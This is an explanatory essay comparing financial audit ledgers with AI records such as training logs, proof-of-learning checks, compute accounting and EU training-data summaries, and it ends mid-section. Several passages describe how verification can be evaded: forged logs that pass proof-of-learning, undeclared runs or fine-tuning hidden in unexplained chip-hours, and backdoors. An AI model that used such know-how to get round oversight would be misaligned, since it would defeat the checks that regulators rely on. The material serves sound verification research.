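# The missing transaction ledger in audits of AI system behavior

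## What a ledger does in a financial audit

In a financial audit, an independent auditor examines the financial statements that an organization's managers prepare. The auditor compares the figures with the organization's own records and with information from outsiders, then gives an opinion on whether the statements present the organization's finances fairly. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates the modern practice to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited statements to their investors.

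Companies, regulators and researchers now audit artificial intelligence (AI) systems too. They check what a system does, or how its developer manages it, against a law, a standard or the developer's own promises, and many of them use the financial audit as their model. For example, *Financial Assurance* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), called the assurance system for financial accounting "an obvious referent for AI assurance". Mökander also finds the analogy useful but warns that it has limits.

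A financial auditor works from a ledger, the complete, classified record of an organization's transactions, whose entries add up to its reported balances. Nobody keeps such a record of an AI system's behavior, though developers and users do keep other records, such as logs of training runs, test results and conversations. Whether any of these can substitute for a ledger depends on what a ledger contributes to an audit.

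### Double entry and the roll-forward

Under the double-entry method, bookkeepers record each transaction in at least two accounts, once as a debit and once as a credit, for the same amount. An account is a running list for one kind of thing, such as cash, wages or sales.

When a company repairs a customer's factory machinery for 12,000 and lets the customer pay later, its bookkeeper debits 12,000 to receivables, the account for money that customers owe, and credits 12,000 to sales. When the customer pays, the bookkeeper debits cash and credits receivables. Every entry has equal debits and credits, so total debits across all the accounts must always equal total credits. If they differ, someone has made a mistake.

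Entries go first into a journal, in date order, and then into the general ledger, which sorts them by account. A busy account usually also has a subsidiary ledger. For receivables, this has one page per customer, and the balances on those pages must add up to the receivables balance in the general ledger. The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025), the UK version of the international standard ISA 500, groups the journals and ledgers with the invoices, contracts and worksheets that support them as "accounting records".

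The structure allows a simple check that accountants call a roll-forward: opening balance plus additions minus reductions equals closing balance. Suppose customers owed the repair company 200,000 at the start of the year. During the year the company made credit sales of 900,000 and received 850,000 from customers. Then

200,000 + 900,000 − 850,000 = 250,000

and 250,000 is the figure for receivables that the company reports.

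Each of the four numbers can also be checked against another record. The 200,000 is last year's closing balance, which last year's auditor examined. The 900,000 also appears in the sales account, where it feeds reported revenue. The 850,000 also appears in the cash account, which can be compared with the bank's list of deposits. The 250,000 is the total owed by named customers, and an auditor can write to each of them to confirm the amount. A manager who wants to show 280,000 therefore has to invent 30,000 of sales, hide 30,000 of receipts or alter the opening balance, and an auditor could detect any of those changes by comparing it with another record.

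### Testing the entries in both directions

Arithmetic can show that a ledger's entries agree with one another, but not that they are true. Auditors divide the question of truth into occurrence, which means that recorded events happened, and completeness, which means that the books contain every event that happened. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) takes the same pair from ISA 315, the standard on assessing the risks of misstatement. ISA 315 was last revised in 2019, and the UK version is the FRC's *ISA (UK) 315 (Revised July 2020)* (2020). The equivalent American list, in the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's audit-evidence standard, *AS 1105*, has five assertions that managers make, openly or by implication, when they publish accounts: occurrence, completeness, valuation, rights and obligations, and presentation.

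To test occurrence, the auditor picks entries from the 900,000 of sales in the ledger and traces each one back to an invoice, a customer's order and a job sheet signed by the customer. An entry with no supporting documents may be fictitious. To test completeness, she takes job sheets that the engineers filled in on site and traces each one forward to the sales account. A job sheet with no matching entry suggests a missing sale.

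The two tests are not interchangeable, as the FRC's text shows with the example of money that a company owes its suppliers. If the auditor suspects that the company has overstated these debts, testing the recorded debts is useful. If she suspects that it has understated them, testing the recorded debts is irrelevant because the missing debts are not among them. She has to look at payments made after the year end, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and goods that arrived without a matching bill.

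Software has changed tests of occurrence more than tests of completeness. The PCAOB (2024) amended AS 1105 to address technology-assisted analysis of electronic information, and the standard now lists automation as one reason to test every item in an account instead of a sample. This greatly improves tests of occurrence, but an auditor whose software matches all 900,000 recorded sales to invoices has still not tested whether any sales are missing from the list.

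### A sale that nobody recorded

Suppose that a manager at the repair company arranges a job worth 40,000 and keeps it out of the books. He writes the invoice on his own computer, and the customer pays into a bank account that the books do not mention.

The books still balance, since both halves of the entry are missing. The roll-forward still gives 250,000, and every recorded sale has its invoice. The forward test also passes if the manager kept the job sheet out of the files, because the auditor can only trace forward from documents she can find. She might compare the year's sales with the hours the engineers worked and notice that revenue looks low. But the missing sale is a little over 4 per cent of the true total of 940,000, and a few slow weeks would explain a gap of that size.

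The reported 250,000 is also correct, because the customer has paid and owes nothing. With the sale and its payment put back in, the roll-forward is 200,000 + 940,000 − 890,000 = 250,000. An auditor who wrote to this customer and asked only for the year-end balance would get an answer that agreed with the ledger. But sales are 40,000 too low, and the company is missing 40,000 in cash.

An auditor can expose the theft with an independent record, meaning a record of the same events written by a party that the audited company does not control. Two such records exist here. The customer's purchase ledger lists the job, so the auditor finds it if she asks the customer for the year's transactions as well as the balance. The FRC's text allows this kind of request, since third-party confirmations need not be limited to account balances. The bank that holds the undisclosed account also has a record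 of the payment, and if the account is in the company's name, the bank can disclose it when the auditor asks for a list of every account. Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same events, in both directions, and explaining every difference. Zhao describes the completeness test in the same terms, with auditors tracing from independent sources, such as third-party confirmations, into the books.

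An outsider's record can become less reliable if the company handles it before the auditor does. A dishonest manager who downloads a bank statement and forwards it to the auditor could alter it first. In such cases, the PCAOB requires the auditor to learn where the company got the information and how it handled it, and then to test either the file for changes or the company's controls over receiving and keeping the information. An auditor who gets the statement directly from the bank avoids most of that work.

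### Four properties that make a ledger useful

A ledger lists a population, the full set of items that an auditor wants to draw a conclusion about from a sample. If the sales account holds 1,500 entries, a random sample of 60 lets the auditor draw a conclusion about all 1,500, and she knows which entries she has not tested. AS 1105 distinguishes sampling from selecting items because they are large or suspicious. Selecting such items may be sensible, but the auditor cannot project the results to the rest of the population. More refined sampling designs, such as monetary-unit sampling, also require this list. The ledger is also a closed record, meaning that it is supposed to list every item of its kind for a stated period, so someone can in principle find an omission. For example, if invoices are numbered, an auditor who sees invoice 1041 followed by 1043 can ask about 1042.

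A ledger's entries add up to the figure the company reports, so reported revenue of 250,000 is the sum of particular lines. This lets the auditor measure the effect of any error she finds. A sale entered at 9,000 instead of 4,000 overstates revenue by 5,000, and she can compare that with the total to decide whether it matters to a reader of the accounts. A company's correspondence with its customers may be just as truthful as its ledger and more detailed, but the reported figure can't be calculated from the letters.

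Customers, banks, suppliers and tax authorities keep matching records for their own purposes, and their interests often conflict with the company's. A customer, for example, has good reason to keep proof of a payment that the company would rather leave out of its books. These outside records exposed the missing 40,000 after all the other checks had found no problem.

Finally, fixed rules determine what the bookkeeper must enter. Accounting rules settle when a repair counts as a sale, for what amount, and in which year if the engineers finish on 30 December and the invoice goes out on 6 January. Without such rules, no one can judge whether a record is complete. Accountants settled them long ago, but for an AI system it is far from obvious what belongs in the record. The unit could be a conversation, a single answer, an action taken through a software tool, or a request the system refused.

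### Audit evidence and the standard procedures

The ledger and the outsiders' records are both sources of audit evidence, the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion. ISA 500 defines audit evidence to include information that contradicts the managers' assertions as well as information that supports them. Missing information can also be evidence, as when a manager refuses to put a statement in writing. AS 1105 has much the same definition.

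Evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. Its quality depends on relevance and reliability. Relevance is the logical connection between the information and the assertion under test, and the direction of testing affects it, as the case of supplier debts shows. Reliability depends on the information's source and how it was obtained. By the FRC's rules of thumb, evidence from independent sources outside the company is more reliable than evidence from within it, and internal records are more reliable when the company has effective controls over them. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than what she infers, documents are better than oral accounts, and originals are better than copies. The FRC also allows important exceptions, such as an independent source that does not know the subject. A large quantity of evidence may not make up for its poor quality.

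Both standards describe the same seven procedures for obtaining evidence.

| Procedure | What the auditor does | At the repair company |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines a document or a physical asset | Reads the signed job sheet behind a recorded sale |
| Observation | Watches other people carry out a process | Watches a clerk match payments to invoices |
| External confirmation | Obtains a written answer directly from a third party | Asks customers what they bought, paid and owe |
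| Recalculation | Checks the arithmetic | Adds up the customers' balances to see if they reach 250,000 |
| Reperformance | Independently repeats a procedure or control that staff carried out | Redoes the monthly comparison of the cash account with the bank's list |
| Analytical procedures | Studies plausible relationships among figures and follows up oddities | Compares sales with engineers' hours |
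| Inquiry | Questions knowledgeable people inside or outside the company | Asks the manager why sales dipped in the autumn |

Two of these carry explicit warnings. Inquiry alone ordinarily does not give enough evidence that there is no material misstatement, so an auditor cannot rely only on asking managers whether the books are right. Observation covers only the time when the auditor is watching, and people may work differently when they are watched.

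The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026), which writes the ISAs, released drafts of a new ISA 500 and two related standards on 5 August 2026. Comments are open until 15 December, according to the IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final texts for the last quarter of 2027. The board wants at least 18 months between approval and application, so the present ISA 500 should govern audits until about the middle of 2029.

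*IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), published by the Australian standard setter, the AUASB, summarizes two of the proposed changes that matter for anyone who hopes to use computer logs as evidence. Under the draft, information becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied procedures to it, so a file is not evidence merely because the company has handed it over. The draft also names five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The auditor would have to evaluate reliability, not just consider it as the present text requires, but would judge which attributes matter for the purpose at hand.

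### What the ledger leaves open

The ledger records that customers owe 250,000, but not how much of that they will pay. If the company expects to lose 15,000 to customers who go bankrupt, it should report the receivables at 235,000. The 15,000 is an estimate of future losses, so the auditor can test the data behind it and question the assumptions, but she cannot trace it to an invoice. Valuations raise the same difficulty, especially for assets that nobody trades, where a company may hire a specialist to model a price.

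Managers' intentions are even harder to verify. A company may value a building on the basis that it plans to keep it, but according to the FRC's text, there may be little information to support such a plan. The FRC suggests that the auditor look at whether managers have carried out their stated intentions before, what reasons they give for the current plan, and whether they are able to carry it out.

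Collusion defeats the ledger differently, by corrupting the outside record. If a clerk at the customer's firm takes a share of the 40,000 and books the payment under another supplier's name, the customer's purchase ledger will agree with the false books. Auditors do not promise to catch every such fraud. When it introduced a revised standard on fraud, which applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, the IAASB (2025) kept primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud with the company's management and those who oversee it. The auditor must obtain reasonable assurance, which means enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level. Under AS 1105, she need not be an expert in authenticating documents.

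Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, raises a more general doubt. Mökander draws on Power's book *The Audit Society* (1997) for the idea that auditing is a "ritual of verification" whose main product is comfort. In a related article, "Making Things Auditable" (1996), Power argues that auditability is something people create, by keeping records in a form that auditors can check and by agreeing to accept certain methods of checking, rather than a natural property of the things auditors examine. The repair company's receivables are auditable because generations of merchants, lawmakers and accountants developed invoices, bank statements and rules about what counts as a sale.

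Power also warned that organizations under audit begin to produce whatever the auditor can check, and that the auditor's attention shifts from the activity itself to the system of records and controls around it. For instance, it is much easier to check whether a university has documented its procedures for reviewing its teaching than whether it teaches well.

If his argument that record-keeping creates auditability also holds for AI systems, developers could build at least some of the missing ledger. But they could also build records that are easy to check and contain little information about how a system behaves. One way to tell the difference may be to compare a developer's records with records that the developer did not write. In the case of the missing 40,000, the company's own records were orderly and consistent, but they did not help the auditor until the auditor compared them with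 a record that the company did not write.

### Claims about events and claims about tendencies

A claim about events is a claim about what a system did in a stated period, such as "Customers paid us 850,000 last year" or "the assistant sent no email outside the firm in March without a person's approval". Such a claim covers a finite set of items, so if a closed record lists them all and an independent record confirms the list, an auditor can check the items and determine whether the claim is true.

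A claim about tendencies is a claim about what a system would do under stated conditions, including ones that have not yet arisen. An example is "The assistant will not send confidential files to outsiders, even if someone tries to trick it." A complete log of March cannot prove this claim, because someone could later try a trick that nobody tried in March. The log is still evidence, just as a company's past bad debts help it estimate next year's. But that estimate is reliable only to the extent that next year's customers resemble last year's, and the ledger cannot guarantee that they will. Financial auditors also assess claims about tendencies, such as estimates of unpaid debts and managers' stated intentions, but an audit mainly concerns a list of past transactions.

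In AI auditing the proportions are often reversed. Mökander defines auditing as a structured check of an entity's past or present behavior against set standards. Yet one of the two main types of audit in his review examines the system's own properties and capabilities, including things it could do but may never have done. The other type examines how the developer governs its work. Zhao draws a similar line for agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools. An agent's configuration can show what it could do, but only a record of a run shows what it did. He lists several claims that organizations make about their agents, including that an evaluation shows the agent is safe to deploy. He also argues that a bare "our agent is safe" fails before anyone opens a record, because it names no policy, no period and no records that would settle it. Regulators and customers still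 ask for this sort of assurance, because they are deciding whether to let the system act in future, among users and requests that no existing record contains.

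## Training logs as a record of how a model was made

Training logs resemble a ledger more than any other record AI developers keep, because their entries show the successive steps that produced the finished model. An auditor can also examine them before the model has acted on anyone's behalf.

A model consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Large language models have billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights. At each step, the software gives the model a batch of examples and measures how wrong its predictions are (the loss). It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (the gradient) and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

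A well-kept training run leaves behind the data and the order in which the software used it, the training code, settings such as the size of each adjustment to the weights, and the random seeds, which are the starting numbers for the software's random choices. It also leaves a curve of the loss over time and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. Most commercial developers keep these records to themselves. But EleutherAI, a research group, published checkpoints of its Pythia language models and the exact order of their training data, so outsiders can check these records without its help. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) did this for Pythia models of up to 1 billion weights in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. A log of the data's order does not show where the data originally came from.

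### A roll-forward for weights

Consider a toy model with a single weight that starts at 2.00. Three steps of training change it by −0.30, +0.05 and −0.10, so

2.00 − 0.30 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 1.65

and a weight of 1.65 is the finished model. The same identity holds for every weight in a real model: the starting value plus all the updates equals the final value.

The auditor needed the bank's list of deposits to check the repair company's receipts. She can check the −0.30 without an outside source by recalculating it from the starting weight, the batch and the settings. But she can't test an entry in isolation. Each update depends on the weights that the previous updates produced, so the order of the entries matters in a way that the order of a year's sales does not.

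Training logs seldom contain every update. Choi and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps. At four bytes per weight, saving a copy after every step would take about 9 terabytes, and this model is tiny by current standards. They saved a copy every 1,000 steps instead. Each checkpoint therefore combines the effects of 1,000 updates, and an auditor has to redo those steps to test it.

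### Proof-of-learning and its tolerance

Jia and colleagues turned this idea into a formal test in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. They wanted to help people prove that they had trained a model themselves, or check that a contractor had really done the training. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, restate the definition. The log is a series of entries, each with the weights wᵢ and the data xᵢ used at that point. It is valid if, at every logged step i,

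d(wᵢ₊₁, g(wᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here g is the update rule, so g(wᵢ, xᵢ) is the weights the verifier gets when she redoes the step. The log records the next weights as wᵢ₊₁. The function d measures the distance between these two sets of weights, usually as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between individual weights. The verifier accepts the step if that distance is at most ε, the tolerance.

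She needs a tolerance because honest recalculation does not give exactly the same answer. Computers round their numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can change the last digits, and graphics processors (GPUs) often use whichever order runs fastest at the time. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by recomputing the logs of four small models, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights. For one image model, the distance was about 10⁻⁸ when the work was repeated on the same GPU and 10⁻⁷ on a different one. Forcing the GPU to use a fixed order reduced the distance to zero on the same GPU but raised it to 10⁻⁶ on the other. Low-precision number formats, which speed up training, made the error up to 1,000 times larger.

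A verifier who owns only one type of GPU may therefore set the tolerance too low. If she measures an error of 10⁻⁸ on her own machine and uses that as the limit, she will reject an honest developer who trained on different hardware. A looser limit leaves room for a false log. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have already constructed false logs that pass the proof-of-learning check with less computation than honest training.

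### Checking the data as well as the computation

Proof-of-learning was meant to stop someone who wanted to avoid the cost of training. An auditor may instead face a developer who paid the full cost and wants to hide what went into the model. Choi and colleagues addressed this case in 2023 with proof-of-training-data. The developer hands over a training transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the verifier runs several tests on it.

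Some of the protection has to be in place before training starts. The developer computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every item of data, combines the hashes with a random number of their choice and hashes the result again. The final hash is the seed that fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one item in the declared dataset later would change the seed and therefore the whole order, so the checkpoints would no longer match the data they are supposed to have come from. The seed is a little like pre-numbered invoices, which make it harder to rewrite a sales record afterwards.

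A test that needs less computation relies on a pattern that the three researchers observed in their GPT-2 and Pythia experiments. A language model does unusually well on the text it has just trained on, and the advantage fades as training continues. The verifier measures this advantage by taking the model's average loss on text that the developer held back from training and subtracting its loss on a passage from the log. If the log is true, the result should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that passage. When the verifier samples 1 per cent of the data, the new tests take about 1.3 per cent of the original training computation. She can then use the rest of her computing budget to retrain the segments that look suspicious.

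These tests correspond to occurrence and completeness. The memory test checks occurrence, or whether the model really trained on the listed data. It cannot detect unlisted data, since the verifier doesn't know which passages to try. Choi and colleagues showed this by secretly adding data to one segment of a GPT-2 run, either 50 per cent more of the same kind of text or 5 per cent of computer code from elsewhere. The memory test did not detect the additions, but the weights had changed more than usual in that segment, and retraining it on the declared data did not reproduce the recorded checkpoint.

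So the roll-forward can expose a missing entry in a training log, though it could not expose the repair company's missing sale, because the missing payment cancelled it. An undeclared batch of data changes the weights the auditor reconciles to, and no matching omission cancels that change.

The method has serious limits, which its inventors list. It can miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, so it does not yet catch copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden behaviors planted to respond to a secret trigger. The developer must trust the verifier with confidential data and weights, and the verifier needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own outputs, because nobody can fix the data in advance. This is a large gap because developers now rely on reinforcement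 learning to shape how language models behave.

### How many segments to redo

Choi and colleagues point out that a government that reran every training run in full would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. A verifier must therefore sample. A training log is well suited to sampling because it lists all of its segments, so the population is known.

Nguyen and colleagues work out the odds for SciCheck, a system for scientists who want to verify one another's training runs. The scientist records a fingerprint of the checkpoints on a tamper-evident ledger after each pass through the data. Only then does a random draw decide which segments the verifier will redo. If a share s of the segments is fabricated and she redoes k of them, the chance that she catches at least one is at least

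1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

An auditor who checks 22 segments at random has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one fabricated segment if a tenth of them are fabricated, but she needs to check 230 for the same chance if only one in a hundred is. As in a financial audit, sampling is therefore good at finding widespread fabrication and poor at finding a small, deliberate insertion.

In tests on models of 100,000 to 500,000 weights, SciCheck wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4 per cent of honest runs, depending on the type of model. None of the statistical detectors tested, which did not redo any training steps, could separate fabricated runs from honest ones. Redoing segments took under 1.5 seconds per submission, but the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining, mainly because the verifier also trains a reference model. That is acceptable in a laboratory, but no regulator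 could afford it for a frontier model.

### Can different data produce the same weights?

A log that passes these checks shows that the declared data could have produced the weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that such a log cannot rule out other data. Each update is an average over a batch, and two different batches can have nearly the same average, so in theory two different datasets can lead to the same weights. The paper concludes that even a full training history cannot formally prove that the developer left out a particular item, such as the records of a person who had asked for them to be deleted, and that an outsider could at most audit whether the developer had used a suitable procedure.

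For at least 98.8 per cent of the items in a standard set of handwritten digits, and 87.8 per cent in a set of small photographs, Kong and colleagues produced a passing log of a training run without that item. They failed for unusual items, which had no close substitutes.

Later work has weakened this result a good deal. Suliman and colleagues compared the errors in such substitute logs with the errors from honest recalculation. When the substitution affected a whole batch, its error was at least 10,000 times larger than the honest error in two of the three number formats tested, and 100 times larger in the third, the least precise. A verifier who had measured the honest error would notice the substitution. The margin was much smaller when only one example in a batch of 100 changed. In the least precise format, the two errors were sometimes the same size, though not consistently over the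 run.

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Baluta and colleagues, sets a stricter standard. It gives conditions that a verifier can check at a given step and that, if met, prove no other data could have produced exactly that update. The conditions held at every checkpoint sampled in the experiments. Suliman and colleagues object that this standard requires the original hardware and software, which a verifier often won't have. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports the view that substitutes are rare with a mathematical bound showing that only a small set of data points would have produced nearly the same update. However, the analysis covers one replacement at one step, so it leaves open whether someone could make a change at one step and repair it at another.

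On this evidence, a developer would find it hard to pass off one training history as a completely different one if the verifier sets the tolerance carefully. It is much harder to prove that one ordinary record was not used in training. All the measurements come from models thousands of times smaller than today's leading systems, so the exact margins deserve little weight.

### Cryptographic proofs and ledgers

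Cryptography offers a way to avoid both the tolerance and the trusted verifier. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes verifiable computing as a set of techniques for proving that someone carried out a computation correctly, where checking the proof usually takes much less computation than repeating the work. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the inputs secret, so a developer could prove that certain weights came from certain data without revealing either.

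The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects figures for earlier systems, including Kaizen and ZKAudit, both from 2024, which prove the training of image classifiers one step at a time. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes proofs for LoRA, a lighter form of training that adds a small set of new weights to an existing language model and trains only those.

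| System | What the proof covers | Size of model or task | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million weights | 328 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA step, later merged into a proof of the whole run | 2,048 tokens of text | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds | Under 0.2 seconds |
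| Liang and colleagues | One evaluation of the finished weights | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |

At Kaizen's speed, proving an 18,000-step training run would take about 184 days for a model with a twelfth as many weights as the small GPT-2. Proving a 1,000-step LoRA fine-tuning run would be far more practical, taking five to nine hours. But that proof takes the public base model as given, so it covers only the last and smallest part of the model's history.

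Liang and colleagues handled much larger models, up to 13 billion weights, by proving a model's test score instead of its training. The developer first commits to a set of weights by publishing a fingerprint that makes it impossible to swap them later. The auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well those weights score on it. Proving takes no longer for a model that was trained longer, because the proof does not cover training. The reported times add up separate measurements of parts of the calculation, made on synthetic inputs, so a complete proof could take longer. The auditor gets a useful, trustworthy test result on the text she chose, but no record of training.

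Cryptography can also protect the log without proving the training, which takes less computation. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a training ledger in the form of a hash chain, where each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain. They state that it establishes the integrity of the records but does not prove that the training computation was correct. A developer can still put a false entry into the chain. The chain is useful because it forces the developer to commit to one version of the log before the auditor picks what to check, and the odds in SciCheck depend on that commitment.

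### Runs that nobody logged

Every method so far starts from a log that the developer provides. A developer could present a flawless log of one run and leave out another, just as the repair company's manager kept a job out of the books. SciCheck has this gap by design. Its ledger keeps every run a scientist submits, including the rejected ones, but scientists may experiment freely before submitting anything.

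To check the particular model on sale, the auditor can compare its weights with the last checkpoint in the log. Any later training would show up as a difference. To find out whether the developer trained other models, she needs a total to reconcile the list of runs against. The best candidate is computing time, because a data center has a countable number of chips, a month has a fixed number of hours, and a chip busy with one job has less capacity for another.

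Shavit sketched a framework for verifying rules on large training runs in 2023, which Choi and colleagues took as their starting point. Several works of 2025 developed the accounting side. In *compute accounting*, the verifier estimates how much AI computing a developer did in total and then how much of it the declared work explains. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives this formula for the second quantity:

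chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes to useful work. The verifier deliberately assumes high values for both peak speed and utilization, so the declared work accounts for fewer hours. Any overestimate therefore increases the number of unexplained hours, which counts against the developer.

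Suppose a data center runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can do at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the verifier assumes 40 per cent utilization. The developer declares runs totaling 9.36 × 10²⁴ operations, which the verifier has checked. At that rate, they account for 6.5 million chip-hours. The remaining 700,000 chip-hours could hold about 10²⁴ more operations, so the verifier can rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations in that data center that month, but not one of 10²³. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the same argument, in which the developer tries to show that too little unverified chip time is left for a violation.

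Engineers have proposed several ways to measure a data center's total computing activity. Sensors outside the chips could record when the chips are active. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could sign measurements of their own activity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a possible system in which every job has a receipt and the receipts must add up to the data center's full capacity. Most of these proposals are for hardware that developers do not yet use.

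The reconciliation would also be less exact than a bank reconciliation. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so they do more operations than the job needs, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a developer could exploit the gap. It suggests a physical limit instead. If the links between groups of chips are too slow for joint training, no group can take part in a large run, whatever the logs contain.

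*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports experiments with another measure, the electric current that a GPU draws. The detector compares the current with recordings of declared work and raises an alarm when they differ. It could detect undeclared work but not identify it, because hidden training, honest training and computing unrelated to AI all received similar scores. It also needs reference recordings of honest runs, which a verifier would have to find a way to obtain. The paper cites work by Kimpson and colleagues in which the limit on how much computing could be hidden became much tighter once the verifier could rerun the declared jobs. Compute accounting thus depends on the checks described above, since an unverified declared run could hide other work.

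Two gaps would remain even with perfect meters. First, the accounting covers only the data centers that the verifier knows about, so an undisclosed one would be left out, like the bank account missing from the repair company's books. Independent records, such as the chip seller's invoices or the power company's meter readings, may help here. Second, fine-tuning a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the original computation and can still change how the model responds to dangerous requests, so the fine-tuning would easily go unnoticed among the 700,000 unexplained hours.

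### From weights to behavior

Suppose all of this worked, and the auditor has a complete list of training runs, a verified log of each, and final weights that match the model on sale. She then knows how the model was made about as well as she knows how the repair company arrived at receivables of 250,000.

But a reader of the accounts wants to know the figure of 250,000, while someone deciding whether to use an AI system wants to know what it will do, not what its weights are. No line in the log corresponds to "refuses to help with a fraud". The weights determine the model's response to any particular input, apart from some variation between repeated runs. To predict that response, though, the auditor has to run the model on the input, and she can't do this for every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs of 512 tokens.

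The auditor also cannot use a training log to measure the effect of an error, as she could with a ledger. If she discovers that 1 per cent of the training batches came from an undeclared source, she can correct the log, but she cannot calculate from it whether the model's answers on medical questions have changed, or by how much.

Researchers can divide credit among data sources additively if they first choose a score. To price training data, Xu and colleagues divide a model's score on a fixed test among its data sources using Shapley values, a method from game theory whose shares add up to the total by definition. An exact calculation requires a trained model for every possible combination of sources, or about a million models for 20 sources. Xu and colleagues therefore estimated the shares with a simple text classifier instead of a language model, and they caution that the ranking of sources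 may not carry over to language models. The approach fits Power's account of how people make a thing auditable by agreeing on a way to count it. The shares explain only the score on one test, and a different test would give different shares.

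## Data provenance records and what they say about behavior

A training log can show that a model trained on a certain batch of text at a certain step, but not where the text came from. For that, an auditor needs a provenance record, which traces the items in a dataset back to their sources. It supports the log much as an invoice supports a ledger entry.

### The paperwork behind a dataset

A good provenance record gives each item's source (a website, a book, a user's conversation, another model's output), its license or other permission, its collection date, and how the developer then processed the text, which usually includes removing duplicates and filtering out spam or illegal material. In the fine-tuning system that Akgül and colleagues describe, the developer commits in advance to a manifest of sources, preprocessing steps, licenses and usage quotas, so that any later change to the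 manifest would be detectable.

An auditor can check some data provenance records by ordinary means. If a developer collects 10 million web pages, removes 3 million duplicates and filters out another million, the dataset should hold 6 million. The auditor can rerun the filter on a sample to see whether it rejects the same pages. She can also ask a publisher for its copy of a license agreement.

Scraped pages are harder to trace because there was no sale. The repair company's customer received an invoice and had reasons to keep it. A website's owner has, at most, a server log entry showing that a crawler fetched the page, but not whether the developer kept it, filtered it out or trained on it.

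Many datasets lack even basic provenance information. Akgül and colleagues credit the Data Provenance Initiative, which audits widely used training datasets, with documenting how often licensing and attribution information is missing or ambiguous. Developers who build on such a dataset lack that information too. Models are not much better documented. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite an analysis of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Only 44.2 per cent of the models had a model card, which describes a model and often its training data, and the existing cards followed no common structure.

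### The European Union's public summary

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies the contents of this summary, which must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning. The level of detail required depends on the kind of data.

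| Kind of data | What the provider must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The large ones | The individual works in them |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Limited information | Most details, since the rightsholders already know of the deal |
| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known | Other names, in favor of a general description |
| Scraped web pages | The crawlers, the collection period, and the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content | The remaining domains and all individual pages |
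| Users' data | Minimal information | The conversations themselves |
| Text generated by other AI models | The names of the models, if they are on the market | The generated text |

Small companies may list only the top 5 per cent of domains, or the top 1,000. Providers report the total amount of text, images or other material as one of three very broad ranges, and they need not disclose the mix of sources. An auditor therefore has no exact total to check the parts against.

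The Commission chose this level of detail because the Act requires only a summary, and because it had to weigh the interests of rightsholders against trade secrets. The EU's AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, and it can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it will not check whether a provider used a particular work. The owner of a website outside the top 10 per cent can ask the provider whether it used the site. The Commission recommends that providers answer, but they don't have to.

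After what they call an exhaustive search, Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. They expected enforcement to start on 2 August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty to publish them applied.

### Showing that a model trained on a text

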